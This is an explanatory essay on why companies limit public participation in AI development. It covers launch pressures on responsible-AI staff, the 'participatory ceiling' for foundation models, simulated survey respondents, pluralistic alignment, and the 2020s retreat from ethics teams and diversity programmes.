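For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former responsible-AI staff. These staff work to find and reduce the social harms of their company's systems. They said that engineers and product managers were usually friendly and willing to help, but that problems arose when a suggestion threatened a launch. Executives set launch dates to beat investors' expectations, and product managers controlled the time and money for any extra work. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained a model, when a serious finding could mean missing the launch date.

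Suppose, for example, that a company is making software that sorts tenants' repair requests by urgency. It will sell the software to landlords and plans to release it after 24 weeks.

| Week | What the company does | What tenants could still change |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Managers agree with landlords that the tool should cut repair costs | Its purpose, and whether to build it |
| 4–9 | The team collects old requests and labels them urgent if delay proved expensive | What counts as urgent |
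| 10–15 | The team trains the model and sets the targets it must meet | The targets, and a few of the labels |
| 16–19 | The team builds the app | The screens and the wording |
| 20 | Twelve tenants try the app | The wording |
| 24 | The company releases the product | Little, except through complaints |

In week 20, a tenant points out that the tool gives damp a low score. Landlords can put off dealing with damp quite cheaply, so the old records make it look unimportant, but the damp in her home is making her child's asthma worse. To fix the score, the team would have to count harm to tenants as well as cost. Relabelling the old requests would take five weeks, and retraining and retesting the model another five. With four weeks left, the release would be six weeks late. If each week of delay costs $40,000 in sales, acting on her comment would cost $240,000. In week 3, the team could have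 made the same change by rewriting a page of instructions for the people who label the data.

The product manager changes the app's question about damp, puts the rest on a list for the next version and releases on time. The company can truthfully report that it tested the app with tenants and changed it as a result.

The next version may never fix the problem. Ali and colleagues found that technology companies frequently reorganise their teams, hoping to work faster. One intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects people had already tried. If the company splits up the repair team, the tenant's comment may end up on a list that nobody is responsible for.

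Staff who had joined a project at the idea stage told Ali and colleagues that their suggestions could shape its direction. Moving the tenants' session from week 20 to week 3 would therefore help, and would probably cost no more. But the landlords are still the customers, and even in week 3 they could reply that they are paying for lower repair costs.

### Targets and the business case

Many technology companies give their teams a few main targets, such as revenue or monthly users, and promotions tend to depend on them. Preventing harm doesn't show up in these figures, so an engineer who spends a month on it can look less productive than a colleague who spends the month adding a feature.

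*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews held in late 2019 with 26 people at 19 organisations, most of them in the United States. Most interviewees said that one of their biggest problems was the lack of any measure of what their responsible AI work achieved. People who volunteered for this work didn't know how to describe it in their performance reviews.

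Managers also wanted more proof from people who raised concerns than from people who added features. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had worked at a company that made its money by keeping people on its platform. He was expected to show that the platform caused real-world harm, and that the company would lose more by ignoring it than by slowing users down. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there. An A/B test can show a rise in use within days, but harm may take years to appear, and it may happen where the company doesn't collect data.

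One response is to express ethical concerns as numbers. Widder's *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, based on 75 interviews with technologists and activists, found that some kinds of AI ethics work had gained legitimacy by relying on automation and measurement. This may help someone who can show that a model makes more errors for Black women, but it does less for the tenant with the damp flat, who can explain the problem well but has no statistics.

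Another response is to argue for justice in business terms. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams, and offered to help them make a better product instead. A machine-learning researcher in another study was worried about a project to identify people in photographs. He persuaded his managers to build software that checks whether two photographs show the same person instead, arguing that they didn't have enough staff for the harder task. The tactic worked, but his managers had agreed only that they were short of staff, so with a bigger budget they would have had no reason to drop the original plan.

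The business case also leaves out harms that cost the company nothing. Suppose a manager at the repair-software company thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a newspaper will report on the damp problem, and that the story would cost $2 million. The expected loss is 0.05 × $2,000,000 = $100,000, which is less than the $240,000 cost of the delay, so she releases the product. She would wait only if she thought the chance was above 12 per cent. The child's asthma affects this calculation only through the possible newspaper story, so it gives the least weight to harms suffered by the tenants whom journalists are least likely to hear from.

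Some real managers seem to reason much the same way. One interviewee told Kallina and colleagues that they had reported serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that management cared only about the company's reputation: "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit". Rakova and colleagues' interviewees named disastrous media coverage as the most common reason for their organisations to act, and some would ask in meetings what would happen if ProPublica found out. But an interviewee at a large company told Groves and colleagues that five years of bad headlines about the industry had not affected share prices or revenue.

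The business case is stronger when customers or regulators want the same thing as the people affected. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which teams put more effort into explaining their models' decisions once customers asked for it. In Kallina and colleagues' survey, only 28 per cent of practitioners said they involved people to meet legal requirements, but those who did ranked it among their most important reasons. In the example, landlords have no obvious reason to ask for a tool that would lead them to spend more on damp, so the pressure would have to come from the law.

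### Secrecy and divided supply chains

Participation stays expensive when companies don't share their methods. A team that finds a good way to work with tenants has little reason to publish it, so the next company starts from nothing, makes the same mistakes and concludes that participation is slow and risky. Groves and colleagues' interviewees often said that companies needed to pool what they learned. One thought that AI companies mostly watch one another, in which case a few published successes could lead others to try participation.

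Secrecy also limits what participants can contribute. If the twelve tenants have to sign a non-disclosure agreement before they see the app, they can't ask their neighbours about it or report back to a tenants' group. Each tenant can then speak only for herself, and the company doesn't learn what her neighbours could have told her.

Divided supply chains cause a different problem, because no single company can both receive a complaint and fix its cause. Suppose the repair software runs on another company's language model. The tenant complains to her landlord, who may pass the complaint to the software company. That company can adjust its own scoring but can't retrain the model. The model's developer could retrain it but has never seen the repair requests. The data it needs to check the model for bias may belong to the software company or the landlord.

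Deng and colleagues describe this using the term "accountability horizon", from the legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe and her co-authors, which means the point beyond which a company can't see who did what. They also note that few of the 161 studies looked at supply chains. The mechanism is plausible and practitioners describe it, but nobody knows how many complaints get lost this way.

### Staff who can advise but not block

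Responsible-AI staff or user researchers usually bring participation into a company, and they often have little power. Of Rakova and colleagues' 26 interviewees, 14 worked only on responsible AI and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models it was about to release.

Dedicated jobs have become more common since then, but they don't in themselves bring authority. Ali and colleagues' interviewees often needed a senior executive's backing to delay a launch, and sometimes no executive would give it. Without that support, they relied on tact and personal contacts, so one team might fix a fault that another ignored. A director worked at a large company that academics had publicly criticised several times for racial bias in its algorithms. He said he had never needed to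 consult its fairness team, and that small teams couldn't possibly audit every product.

Outside auditors can have the same difficulty. Ali and colleagues cite a survey by Costanza-Chock and others in which 80 per cent of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. An auditor could say this after just one such recommendation, so the figure doesn't show what share of advice companies ignore.

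Staff who object also take a personal risk. One man left his job partly because he expected to discover a serious problem just before a launch and have no protection if he spoke up. Many interviewees thought the risk was greater for colleagues from marginalized backgrounds. A company may hire such people partly because they notice harms that others miss, then leave them to face the consequences of pointing those harms out.

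Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many of those who declined mentioned non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. People with bad experiences may have been more willing to talk, or more afraid to, so the sample could be too negative or too positive.

Even willing colleagues can misunderstand one another. *Tech workers' perspectives on ethical issues in AI development* (Browne, Drage and McInerney, 2024) draws on feminist theory and on data collected from workers at one major AI company in 2020 and 2021. The word "bias" caused confusion there. One engineer might take it to mean a statistical error and another discrimination, so they could agree to remove it and then do different things. The workers also didn't necessarily see a connection between the company's diversity policies and how it built AI. They worried about monitoring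 and maintaining the company's unwieldy older systems, which made it harder to build and release more ethical products. A study of one company can't show how typical this is, but it suggests that the privilege hazard is hard to discuss in a firm whose engineers regard diversity as a personnel matter.

Ordinary engineers face similar limits. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers in 2022 about ethical concerns from their work, and interviewed 21 of them. They found that a concern was harder to resolve the more it questioned what the company wanted. An engineer who reported a possible fault in safety software for construction cranes got a full investigation, which traced it to a data-entry error. But another engineer saw that rounding map coordinates would wrongly deny some people insurance, and suggested that the system mark borderline cases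 for a further check. The client cut him off, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit.

One engineer suggested making a virtual-reality product usable with one hand and offering a choice of skin colours, as a competitor had done. She was told, "well, nobody asked for it". One-handed testers could have asked for one-handed use if the company had involved them at the start of the project.

Software engineers are well paid, but many of Widder and colleagues' respondents could not risk losing their jobs, citing families, medical conditions and visas. An Indian engineer on a US work visa who loses his job may have to leave the country unless he quickly finds another. Refusing work also often made little difference. One man turned down a contract, saw the company hire someone else, and wished he had taken the work and done it badly.

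The study recruited people who had had ethical concerns, so it can't show how common such concerns are. A larger survey suggests they are widespread. IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports Oslo research in which more than half of 421 developers surveyed in 2024 regretted the social impact of a project at their current company.

A community that a company consults has no more influence than the employee who takes its views to the product manager. The tenants can't delay a release through her if she has no power to delay it herself. Rakova and colleagues presented their early findings at a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed remedies. One recommendation was that people at several levels of a company should be able to veto a project. In the repair example, a veto in week 20 would have forced the company to fix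 the scores or cancel the product. But the person with the veto would still work for the company, so the tenants would depend on her willingness to use it for them.

### The companies' side

Companies have some good reasons for limiting outside participation. Privacy law can prevent them from sharing the data that participants would need to see. All the healthcare studies in Deng and colleagues' review reported that developers had trouble sharing data with clinicians for this reason. Limits on collecting demographic data also make it harder to recruit people from marginalized groups. Before a company shows unfinished features to the public, it has to work out who will approve this and what happens if something goes wrong.

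Companies have legitimate reasons for confidentiality, even if they sometimes also use it as an excuse. If a company reveals a feature months before release, a rival could copy it. User data can also be private. Tenants' repair requests, for example, contain details about their homes and health that they wouldn't want strangers to read.

Speed matters most to small firms. A large company can survive launching six weeks late, but a start-up may run out of money. Deng and colleagues found that start-ups had more trouble than big companies in supporting responsible-AI work. If only one firm consults tenants, it alone pays for the consultation, and its competitors sell to the same landlords sooner. This is an argument for rules that apply to every firm, and most of Groves and colleagues' interviewees wanted some kind of regulation. Two suggested copying the US rules for medical devices, which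 they said require companies to involve patients. Another warned that companies would look for ways round any rule. Deng and colleagues similarly fear that firms will produce paperwork to satisfy a regulator without changing their decisions.

The director who said that small teams can't audit everything also made a reasonable point. A company with hundreds of products can't hold long workshops for all of them, and most people wouldn't want to attend. It has to limit workshops to the products that could do the most damage.

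These reasons justify limiting participation better than they justify delaying it. In week 3, the repair-software company could ask tenants what makes a repair urgent, without showing them code or private data. Its rivals would have nothing to copy yet, and the session would take days rather than weeks.

There is some evidence that wider input improves products. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which users who tested or attacked a system found unusual failures that the company's own staff might have overlooked. But neither their review nor the interview studies measure how much affected communities improved a named product. The clearest measured improvement in a commercial product came after outside criticism, when Microsoft and Face++ responded to *Gender Shades*. The gender-neutral airport scanner may be the closest consultation has come to a success, but the agency that consulted people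 was also the customer and could pay the manufacturer to make the change. Tenants can't pay for changes to the systems their landlords buy, and the landlords may not want to.

### Worker organising

Employees who have little power alone may have more as a group. One of Widder and colleagues' interviewees thought managers would take a threat to resign more seriously if a large part of their staff made it. A single engineer sometimes succeeds. One who worked on hospital software refused to put patients at risk by rushing out an update, and told his manager to discipline or fire him. Management then reconsidered whether the update was needed. But few people are so hard to replace. Only one of the 21 interviewees brought up unions, and he had tried to organise his colleagues by himself.

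The best-known success was at Google in 2018. Thousands of employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which Google was helping the US military to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons, but the military continued the project with other contractors. Google later dismissed staff who protested against a different contract. In 2025 it removed the ban on weapons from its principles, which management could do because the concession employees had won was a company policy.

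Organising of this kind suits simple demands, such as ending a contract. It is much harder to get thousands of people to sign a letter about a design detail, such as how a repair tool labels damp.

A permanent institution can deal with smaller questions. Deng and colleagues cite a German study in which the country's tradition of works councils, elected bodies that represent a company's employees, had helped establish ethical rules for AI. Like the Norwegian agreements of the 1970s, works councils give workers rights that they don't have to win again for each product. The councils could help an engineer who wants more time to fix the damp scores, but the tenants have no vote in them.

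## Can participation work for models that serve everyone?

Tenants who test a repair app know what it is for, and the company that makes it can find out who they are. But the developer of the general-purpose language model underneath the app trains it before knowing how it will be used or by whom, and other firms then adapt it for schools, banks and hospitals. People's input is valuable mainly because they know a particular place or job, so it's hard to say whom the developer should ask, or about what.

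These models also serve a very large number of people. eWEEK's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026) reports about 900 million weekly users in February 2026, and The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) reports close to a billion by the middle of the year. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* shows that more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly use a language other than English. The company's 2025 survey was limited to people who could read English and had one participant for roughly every 900,000 weekly users. These figures leave out people who never use a chatbot themselves but whose landlord or doctor does.

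### Depth, numbers and reuse

In *Participation versus scale*, Young, Ehsan and colleagues (2024) identify three differences between commercial AI and community-based participation. Companies develop AI centrally, while participation happens in many separate places. Companies deal with "calculable" publics, such as users in an age band, whereas communities define themselves. Companies also tend to value public input for its benefit to the product, while the participatory tradition also values it for its own sake.

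A developer has to trade off how deeply it involves people, how many it involves and how widely it can reuse what they tell it. Suppose it pays for 10,000 hours of participants' time. It could spend 100 hours with each of 100 people, or 15 minutes with each of 40,000. The 100 people could learn how the system works and change their minds, but they might all come from one city. The 40,000 could represent a country, but in 15 minutes they could do little more than answer set questions.

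In *Participatory AI?*, Young (2025) traces these choices to different traditions. Community-based research relies on long partnerships and tends to produce small systems for local needs. Citizens' assemblies use random samples of the public, and Meta and Stanford have run forums on this model with thousands of people around the world. One question was whether users should have romantic relationships with chatbots. Young admires the scale of such projects but worries that the questions are abstract and that answers from people with little at stake dilute those from the people most affected.

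Reuse makes the questions even more abstract, because an answer that applies everywhere can't depend on local detail. In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) give the example of a high-school teacher who could say a lot about the risks of an AI tutor in her own classroom, but much less about whether a language model should prioritise being respectful over conveying clear intentions.

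Young and colleagues don't think these tensions are permanent. Commercial AI reached its present scale through heavy investment in infrastructure, and they argue that participation needs infrastructure of its own. One encouraging precedent, cited in *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025), is a project by Nekoto and others that built machine translation for over 30 African languages, with contributors who often had no formal training. But translation is unusually easy to divide up, because speakers of each language can work independently and mostly agree on what a good translation looks like. Contributors can't similarly divide up the question of how a chatbot should discuss abortion.

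### The participatory ceiling

Suresh and colleagues reviewed the ways in which people outside a development team have had a say in general-purpose models, which they call foundation models. They found four main kinds:

- rating pairs of answers, which developers use to train the model
- helping to write rules, as in Anthropic's public constitution
- red teaming, in which outside experts try to make the model fail
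- work with a particular group, such as artists or disabled people, on the risks that matter to them

Nearly all of this participation was consultation or limited discussion. Participants could influence a model's behaviour, but had little say over whether the developer built it, what data went into it or who could use it. Suresh and colleagues conclude that a "participatory ceiling" limits how much power affected communities can have over a model meant for almost any purpose.

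They give two reasons for the ceiling on participation. The first applies to companies, which answer to shareholders, often deny liability for what others do with their models, and risk public criticism if they bring in advocacy groups. The second would apply even to a university or an open-source project, because somebody has to coordinate the training of one very large model, and that separates the people who build it from the places where others use it.

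The classification involves judgement, and better incentives could raise the ceiling somewhat. But Elmqvist and colleagues, who want to revive the Scandinavian approach for AI, also accept that no community process can realistically overcome the barriers to training a model that may cost over a billion dollars. They concentrate on the systems people build on top of such models.

### Three layers for a maternity clinic

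Suresh and colleagues propose putting most participation in two layers above the shared model. The middle layer, which they call the subfloor, holds data, tests and rules for one field, such as healthcare. A non-profit, a union or a local government could own it. The top layer, or surface, is a particular application.

One of their examples is software that listens to medical appointments and drafts the notes. Suppose a maternity clinic is considering such an assistant.

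| Layer | Who takes part | What they could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model | The developer, under pressure from organisations in the layers above | Which languages to support, whose words to train on and how to pay for them, with the developer keeping the final say |
| Maternal health | Patient groups, midwives, doctors and researchers | What speech to collect, who may use it, which mistakes to test for and when clinics should not use the software |
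| The clinic's assistant | Its patients and staff | Whether to have it, when to switch it off, who checks the notes and how to challenge them |

In the middle layer, a patient group in a mostly Black community could record volunteers speaking African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Black midwives could say which mistakes would be dangerous. For example, the software might record only "headache" when a patient says she keeps telling people about a headache that won't go away. A lasting headache in pregnancy can be a sign of pre-eclampsia, a serious condition. An organisation of Asian American immigrants could contribute other accents and idioms, and ask for tests of how the software records mental health problems.

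The groups could then pool their recordings to adapt one speech recogniser for all of them. Reusing this shared work would save participants' time. If 500 clinics each needed 200 hours of participants' time to test the software properly, they would need 100,000 hours in total. If a shared programme took 2,000 hours and left each clinic with 20 hours of local work, the total would be 12,000 hours.

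The clinic would still have to decide whether to use the software at all, since its patients might not want it listening in the examination room, however accurately it recognises their speech. Suresh and colleagues insist that participants at this level be free to reject the model altogether.

The proposal has weaknesses. If a summary leaves out the headache and the patient comes to harm, the developer, the coalition and the clinic can each blame the others. An adapted model also inherits faults from the model beneath it, and when the developer replaces that model, the coalition may have to repeat its tests. A middle layer that covers something as broad as the whole English language would become another distant institution. The work also falls partly on people who already have too little time. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge most of this, and offer their examples as hypothetical starting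 points.

Some of them have since tried to develop the idea in journalism. In *Ownership, Not Just Happy Talk*, Tseng, Young and colleagues (2025) worked with people in the industry to explore what a journalist-controlled language model might look like. *Flipping the Script on AI in Newsrooms* (2026), from the Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign, reports that about 20 interviewees from small and large newsrooms showed real interest in an alternative to the big technology companies. But money was short, and some publishers were signing deals with AI companies while others resisted them.

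About 40 people discussed next steps at a workshop in April 2026 and thought shared tools were more practical than newsrooms' own models. One candidate was LibreChat, an open-source chat program that a newsroom can connect to its archive. Journalists would control the archive and the instructions, but they would still need someone else's language model. The organisational side was further along, since the NewsGuild, a US media union, had won provisions on AI in 67 collective agreements. Maternity patients have no union to negotiate for them, so a coalition would have to start with much less.

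### Smaller models and public testing

A community can avoid the ceiling by owning the whole model, as Te Hiku Media does. This works best for a narrow task where the community can collect its own data. A coalition of patient groups might manage to build a speech recogniser, but a model that summarises medical conversations needs far more data and computing power, so the coalition would probably have to start with a general-purpose model. Releasing such a model openly helps, but Suresh and colleagues point out that only a few well-resourced institutions can afford to run the largest ones.

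Communities can also own the data. UbuntuAI, an exploratory project, would let African artists build a collection of their work together, license it to AI developers and share the payments. Unlike most of the efforts reviewed, it would give participants something they could withhold from developers.

Another option is to involve people in testing. *Experimental Publics* uses the term in its title for temporary groups that come together to evaluate generative AI, especially when the stakes are high and questions of fact are hard to separate from questions of value. With the maternity notes, for example, whether the software wrote down "headache" is a matter of fact, but patients and doctors may disagree about whether leaving out the patient's frustration is a mistake.

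Testing can continue after release. For software that detects payment fraud, Suresh and colleagues suggest trial purchases by people from groups at high risk of being wrongly refused, a public hotline for complaints, and working groups that look for patterns in them. A clinic could similarly ask patients to check a sample of notes against what they remember saying.

Outsiders can sometimes test a model without its developer's permission, as *Gender Shades* did, so this kind of participation depends less on corporate goodwill than the others. But the developer still decides whether to fix the problems outsiders find, and it can release a model that fails their tests.

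### Simulated participants

A developer may be tempted to simulate people if consulting them is expensive. In silicon sampling, a language model answers a survey as if it were a person with specified traits, such as age, sex and income. Repeating this for many invented people produces a full set of results within hours.

There is some good evidence for the method. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, and the model did at least as well as human forecasters. *Nature* later published an expanded version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*. A developer could reasonably use such a forecast to choose which of several explanations to test with patients.

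But these are average effects across a population. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested whether models could stand in for individuals. They gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to over 500 questions, then compared this "digital twin" with the person in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a twin's answers and the person's was only about 0.20. The twins' accuracy was 0.748 out of 1, compared with 0.746 for simulations given only demographic details and 0.629 for random answers. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not do much better.

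The twins were also less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes. Their answers were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than the real people's answers, and rated online targeting as less intrusive. A company that consulted twins about its hiring software would therefore get too favourable an answer, and the results would be least accurate for poorer applicants.

Language models can also misrepresent minoritized groups directly. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 identities. They asked people to answer as themselves and asked outsiders to imitate members of each group. When the models answered as non-binary people or people with impaired vision, their answers often resembled the outsiders' imitations more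 than those of people in these groups. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 said it couldn't fully see images of crowds at the border, which seems irrelevant to immigration policy.

Wang and colleagues think the training text causes this. People seldom state their identity when they write about something else, so a phrase like "a blind person" often comes from someone who isn't blind. This also affects dominant groups. On the question of what life is like in America, the answers resembled outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. The consequences differ, though, because white people have plenty of other chances to speak for themselves.

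The models also made nearly every group look more uniform than it was. One typical answer described non-binary people's difficulty in getting others to respect their pronouns, while the real participants disagreed about pronouns and about who counts as non-binary. When the model had to answer as a Black man or woman, giving it a typical name instead of a racial label often made its answers more realistic, but didn't remove the problem. The researchers found no misportrayal when the models only had to label or rephrase text.

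They ran these tests in 2023, on models that are now very old. More recent work suggests that part of the problem remains. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested six newer models on 100 questions from each of two US surveys. They compared whole sets of answers, using the ratio

gap = d(real person, nearest simulated person) / d(real person, nearest other real person),

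where each d is the distance within which 95 per cent of the real respondents fall. A gap of 1 means that the simulated people cover the population as well as another sample of real people would. The models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on one survey and between 1.28 and 1.37 on the other.

For comparison, the researchers generated respondents by choosing each answer at random in the same proportions as the real population. These respondents could hold combinations of views that nobody holds, yet they scored better, at 1.16 and 1.25. The comparison is a little unfair because that method used the real results. Stronger models or more reasoning sometimes matched it, but no model did as well as a statistical method that also accounted for how people's answers to pairs of questions are correlated.

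The study included only combinations of characteristics shared by at least 100 respondents, so it doesn't show how well the models represent very small groups. Other evidence suggests that accuracy can vary a lot between groups. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports a study in Singapore by Tan and others, in which simulation worked better for young, male, Chinese and Christian respondents and much worse for Malays aged 35 to 44.

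Even a perfectly accurate simulation would give no power to the people it represents. A simulated patient can't withdraw her recordings, complain to the newspapers or refuse to come back. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) warns that institutions may prefer simulations because real people are slower, more expensive and more likely to resist. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that nobody should simulate a community without its participation. Members should help choose the scenarios, the outcomes and the assumptions about behaviour before anyone builds the model.

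Some designers have tried to claim less for their simulations. *NeuroDivSim* (2026), a tool for checking interface designs with cognitive differences in mind, lets designers inspect and edit its assumptions but is meant not to speak as a neurodivergent person. In *Habermolt* (2026), AI representatives deliberate on behalf of real people. The paper criticises earlier simulations for using people mainly as a source of training data, with no continuing accountability to them. A representative that a person can correct or dismiss is better than an invented one, though someone still needs time to supervise it.

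Simulations seem most defensible as a supplement to consulting real people. A developer could use one to find confusing questions in a survey, or to avoid showing people distressing material unnecessarily. The developer shouldn't count the simulated answers as consultation.

### Pluralistic alignment

The tendency to make people look alike is also a problem for developers who want one model to serve people with different values. Suppose that, for a question about pain relief in labour, 60 per cent of people prefer answer A and 40 per cent prefer answer B. A model that learns to give the more popular answer will give A every time, even to people who prefer B.

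Pluralistic alignment means training models to reflect differing values. A model could set out the different views, adapt its answer to values the user has stated, or give each answer as often as the public would. Matching the public's proportions might suit an opinion forecast, but a pregnant patient wouldn't want her advice chosen at random in proportion to public opinion. Setting out the different views would usually serve her better.

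The demand for consensus led Anthropic's public exercise to drop the statements that divided people most. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (Moats, 2024), a comment responding to OpenAI's grants, offers a way around that demand. It questions whether public input needs to produce agreed, abstract principles, and whether participants must be representative. It favours other kinds of participation, perhaps outside technology companies.

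Pluralistic alignment is only a partial answer because it changes a model's output but leaves the developer in control. The developer still decides which views are reasonable enough to include. Adapting to the user's values also helps only the user, who in the maternity clinic is the doctor. The patient described in the notes may never see the settings. Some outputs also shouldn't vary with people's values. For example, the software should record a lasting headache whatever anyone thinks about childbirth.

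A further technical problem is that the twins' answers varied less than the real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes Peng and colleagues measured, even with hundreds of personal details to draw on. Those twins relied mostly on prompts, so training specifically for pluralism might do better. But a developer would need to test that with people from the groups concerned, which brings back the work it hoped to avoid.

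### Refusing scale or sharing control of it

One possible conclusion is that nobody should build systems at this scale. Klein and D'Ignazio object even to the name "foundation model", because it implies a stable base that others can safely build on. On this view, the participatory ceiling is a reason to choose smaller systems. A community can't meaningfully govern a model that also has to suit everyone else, and inviting it to comment may make the developer's power look more legitimate than it is. A single fault in a shared model can also spread to a clinic, a bank and a school.

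This argument is strongest where people can manage without the model. If midwives can write good notes themselves, the clinic loses little by refusing it, and its patients keep their privacy. The argument is weaker where a smaller system would work much worse, or where no community has the means to build one. Someone who speaks a language with few other digital tools may reasonably prefer a flawed general-purpose model to none.

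Refusal also can't protect people from uses they have no say in. Even if the clinic refuses the model, an insurer could still use it to assess the clinic's patients, and the developer could still train on what those patients write online. This suggests that scale makes public input more necessary, not less. A fault that affects one user in a thousand would reach about 900,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users, and developers will make decisions about languages and training data whether or not they consult anyone.

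The participatory ceiling is less of an obstacle to this than it first appears, because some decisions about a shared model are concrete. People can form a view on whether a company should be allowed to train a model on their medical posts, or whether outside groups should be allowed to test it before release, without imagining every possible use of it. They can also negotiate as a group. In the journalism example, Suresh and colleagues suggest that publishers and writers could pool their copyright claims and demand payment together, which gives them more leverage than separate lawsuits.

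The two conclusions can therefore apply to different decisions. People at a clinic should be able to refuse an assistant they don't want, and smaller systems give them much more control over that decision. They also have a claim to influence the shared model they can't avoid, but for that they need organisations large enough for a developer to take seriously, which patients mostly don't have yet.

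## How have politics and law changed what organisations will do?

Patients with no organisation to represent them could be heard if a developer's own staff took up their case, or if the law required the developer to consult them. In the United States, some of the best-known staff who did such work have lost their jobs since 2020, and since 2025 federal policy has discouraged the ideas they worked with. European law protects affected people rather better but gives them little say.

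### Google's dismissals and the closures that followed

Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades*, led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 they co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of large language models, with the linguist Emily Bender and others. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She asked Google to tell her who had reviewed it and to meet other conditions, and said that if it refused, she would discuss a leaving date. She also emailed colleagues telling them to stop writing diversity documents because, she said, they made no difference. In December Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect.

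Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, told staff that internal reviewers needed two weeks but received the paper only a day before it was due, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Google also called Gebru's email inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her. Her team replied that reviewers often approved papers with a day's notice. More than 2,000 employees signed a letter of protest. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised for the doubts the episode had raised among staff, but not for ending her employment.

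Google fired Mitchell in February 2021. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents and colleagues' private data out of the company. According to press reports, she had used a script to search her email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Mitchell said she had been raising concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal.

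Google's complaints about both women may be accurate, but a late submission doesn't explain why managers wanted the paper withdrawn instead of revised. Reviewers often waived the deadline, so enforcing it against a critic of the company's own technology looks like a pretext. Google investigated Gebru's departure but didn't publish its findings, so outsiders can't tell whether it was.

Other companies later closed teams or cut back their diversity programmes:

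| Date | Company | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Twitter | Laid off nearly all of its machine-learning ethics team after Elon Musk bought the company |
| March 2023 | Microsoft | Laid off the last few members of its ethics and society team, but kept the office that sets its responsible-AI rules |
| November 2023 | Meta | Split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to generative AI |
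| January 2025 | Meta | Ended its main diversity programmes, including those in hiring |
| February 2025 | Google | Dropped its targets for hiring people from underrepresented groups |
| February 2025 | Apple | Kept its programmes, after shareholders voted down a proposal to end them |

These decisions don't show that responsible-AI work shrank overall. Deng and colleagues found that studies since 2023 describe dedicated staff and regular testing more often than earlier studies did. But the kind of work may have changed. Microsoft's ethics and society team had helped designers apply the company's principles to particular products, which is closer to what Costanza-Chock asks for than setting rules centrally.

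### Diversity programmes in 2026

The retreat has since spread well beyond technology. Most of the biggest US companies have made major changes to explicit diversity requirements for their boards, according to Human Resources Director's *U.S. boardrooms are rapidly dropping diversity rules. HR can't ignore the fallout* (2026). Investors and shoppers don't seem to have forced these changes. CBS News' *DEI policies brought no financial penalty for companies that kept them* (2026) describes research that found no detectable reaction from either group against companies that kept their diversity efforts.

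Legal risk is a more likely reason, at least for firms that sell to the government. In March 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to add a clause on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) to their contracts. The clause, set out in the White House's *Addressing DEI Discrimination by Federal Contractors* (2026), commits contractors not to "engage in any racially discriminatory DEI activities". Contractors must also hand over information and reports, as the law firm Cooley (2026) explains, and subcontractors must make the same pledge. Because the clause is about race, it could cover a mentoring scheme for Black women but seems not to cover one for women in general.

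Opponents argue in one lawsuit, described by the law firm Proskauer, that the order violates contractors' freedom of speech and association and exceeds the president's powers over procurement. Nineteen states and Washington, D.C. have asked a federal judge in Maryland to throw out the agencies' implementation of the order, according to Law360's *States Seek Win Over Trump Admin In DEI Contracts Dispute*. In an earlier challenge to two 2025 orders on diversity programmes, an appeals court lifted an injunction against parts of them in February 2026, as HR Dive (2025) reported in an update. The court held that the plaintiffs lacked standing to challenge one of the provisions.

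Data on who holds which jobs may disappear too. Since 1966 larger employers have had to report the sex and race of their workers in each job category to the EEOC, the federal regulator for workplace discrimination. In July 2026 the commission voted 2–1 to propose ending these reports (Olson, 2026, *Federal civil rights agency EEOC votes to scrap 60-year-old workforce diversity reporting*). The proposal then needed a 30-day public comment period and final approval. The reports typically cover 73,000 employers and over 50 million workers. They show, for example, that women held 34.5 per cent of executive and senior management jobs in 2023.

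Andrea Lucas, who chairs the commission, argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate to improve their numbers. That could happen, but ending the reports would remove much of the evidence for or against *Data Feminism*'s claim about who builds data systems.

### The order on "woke AI"

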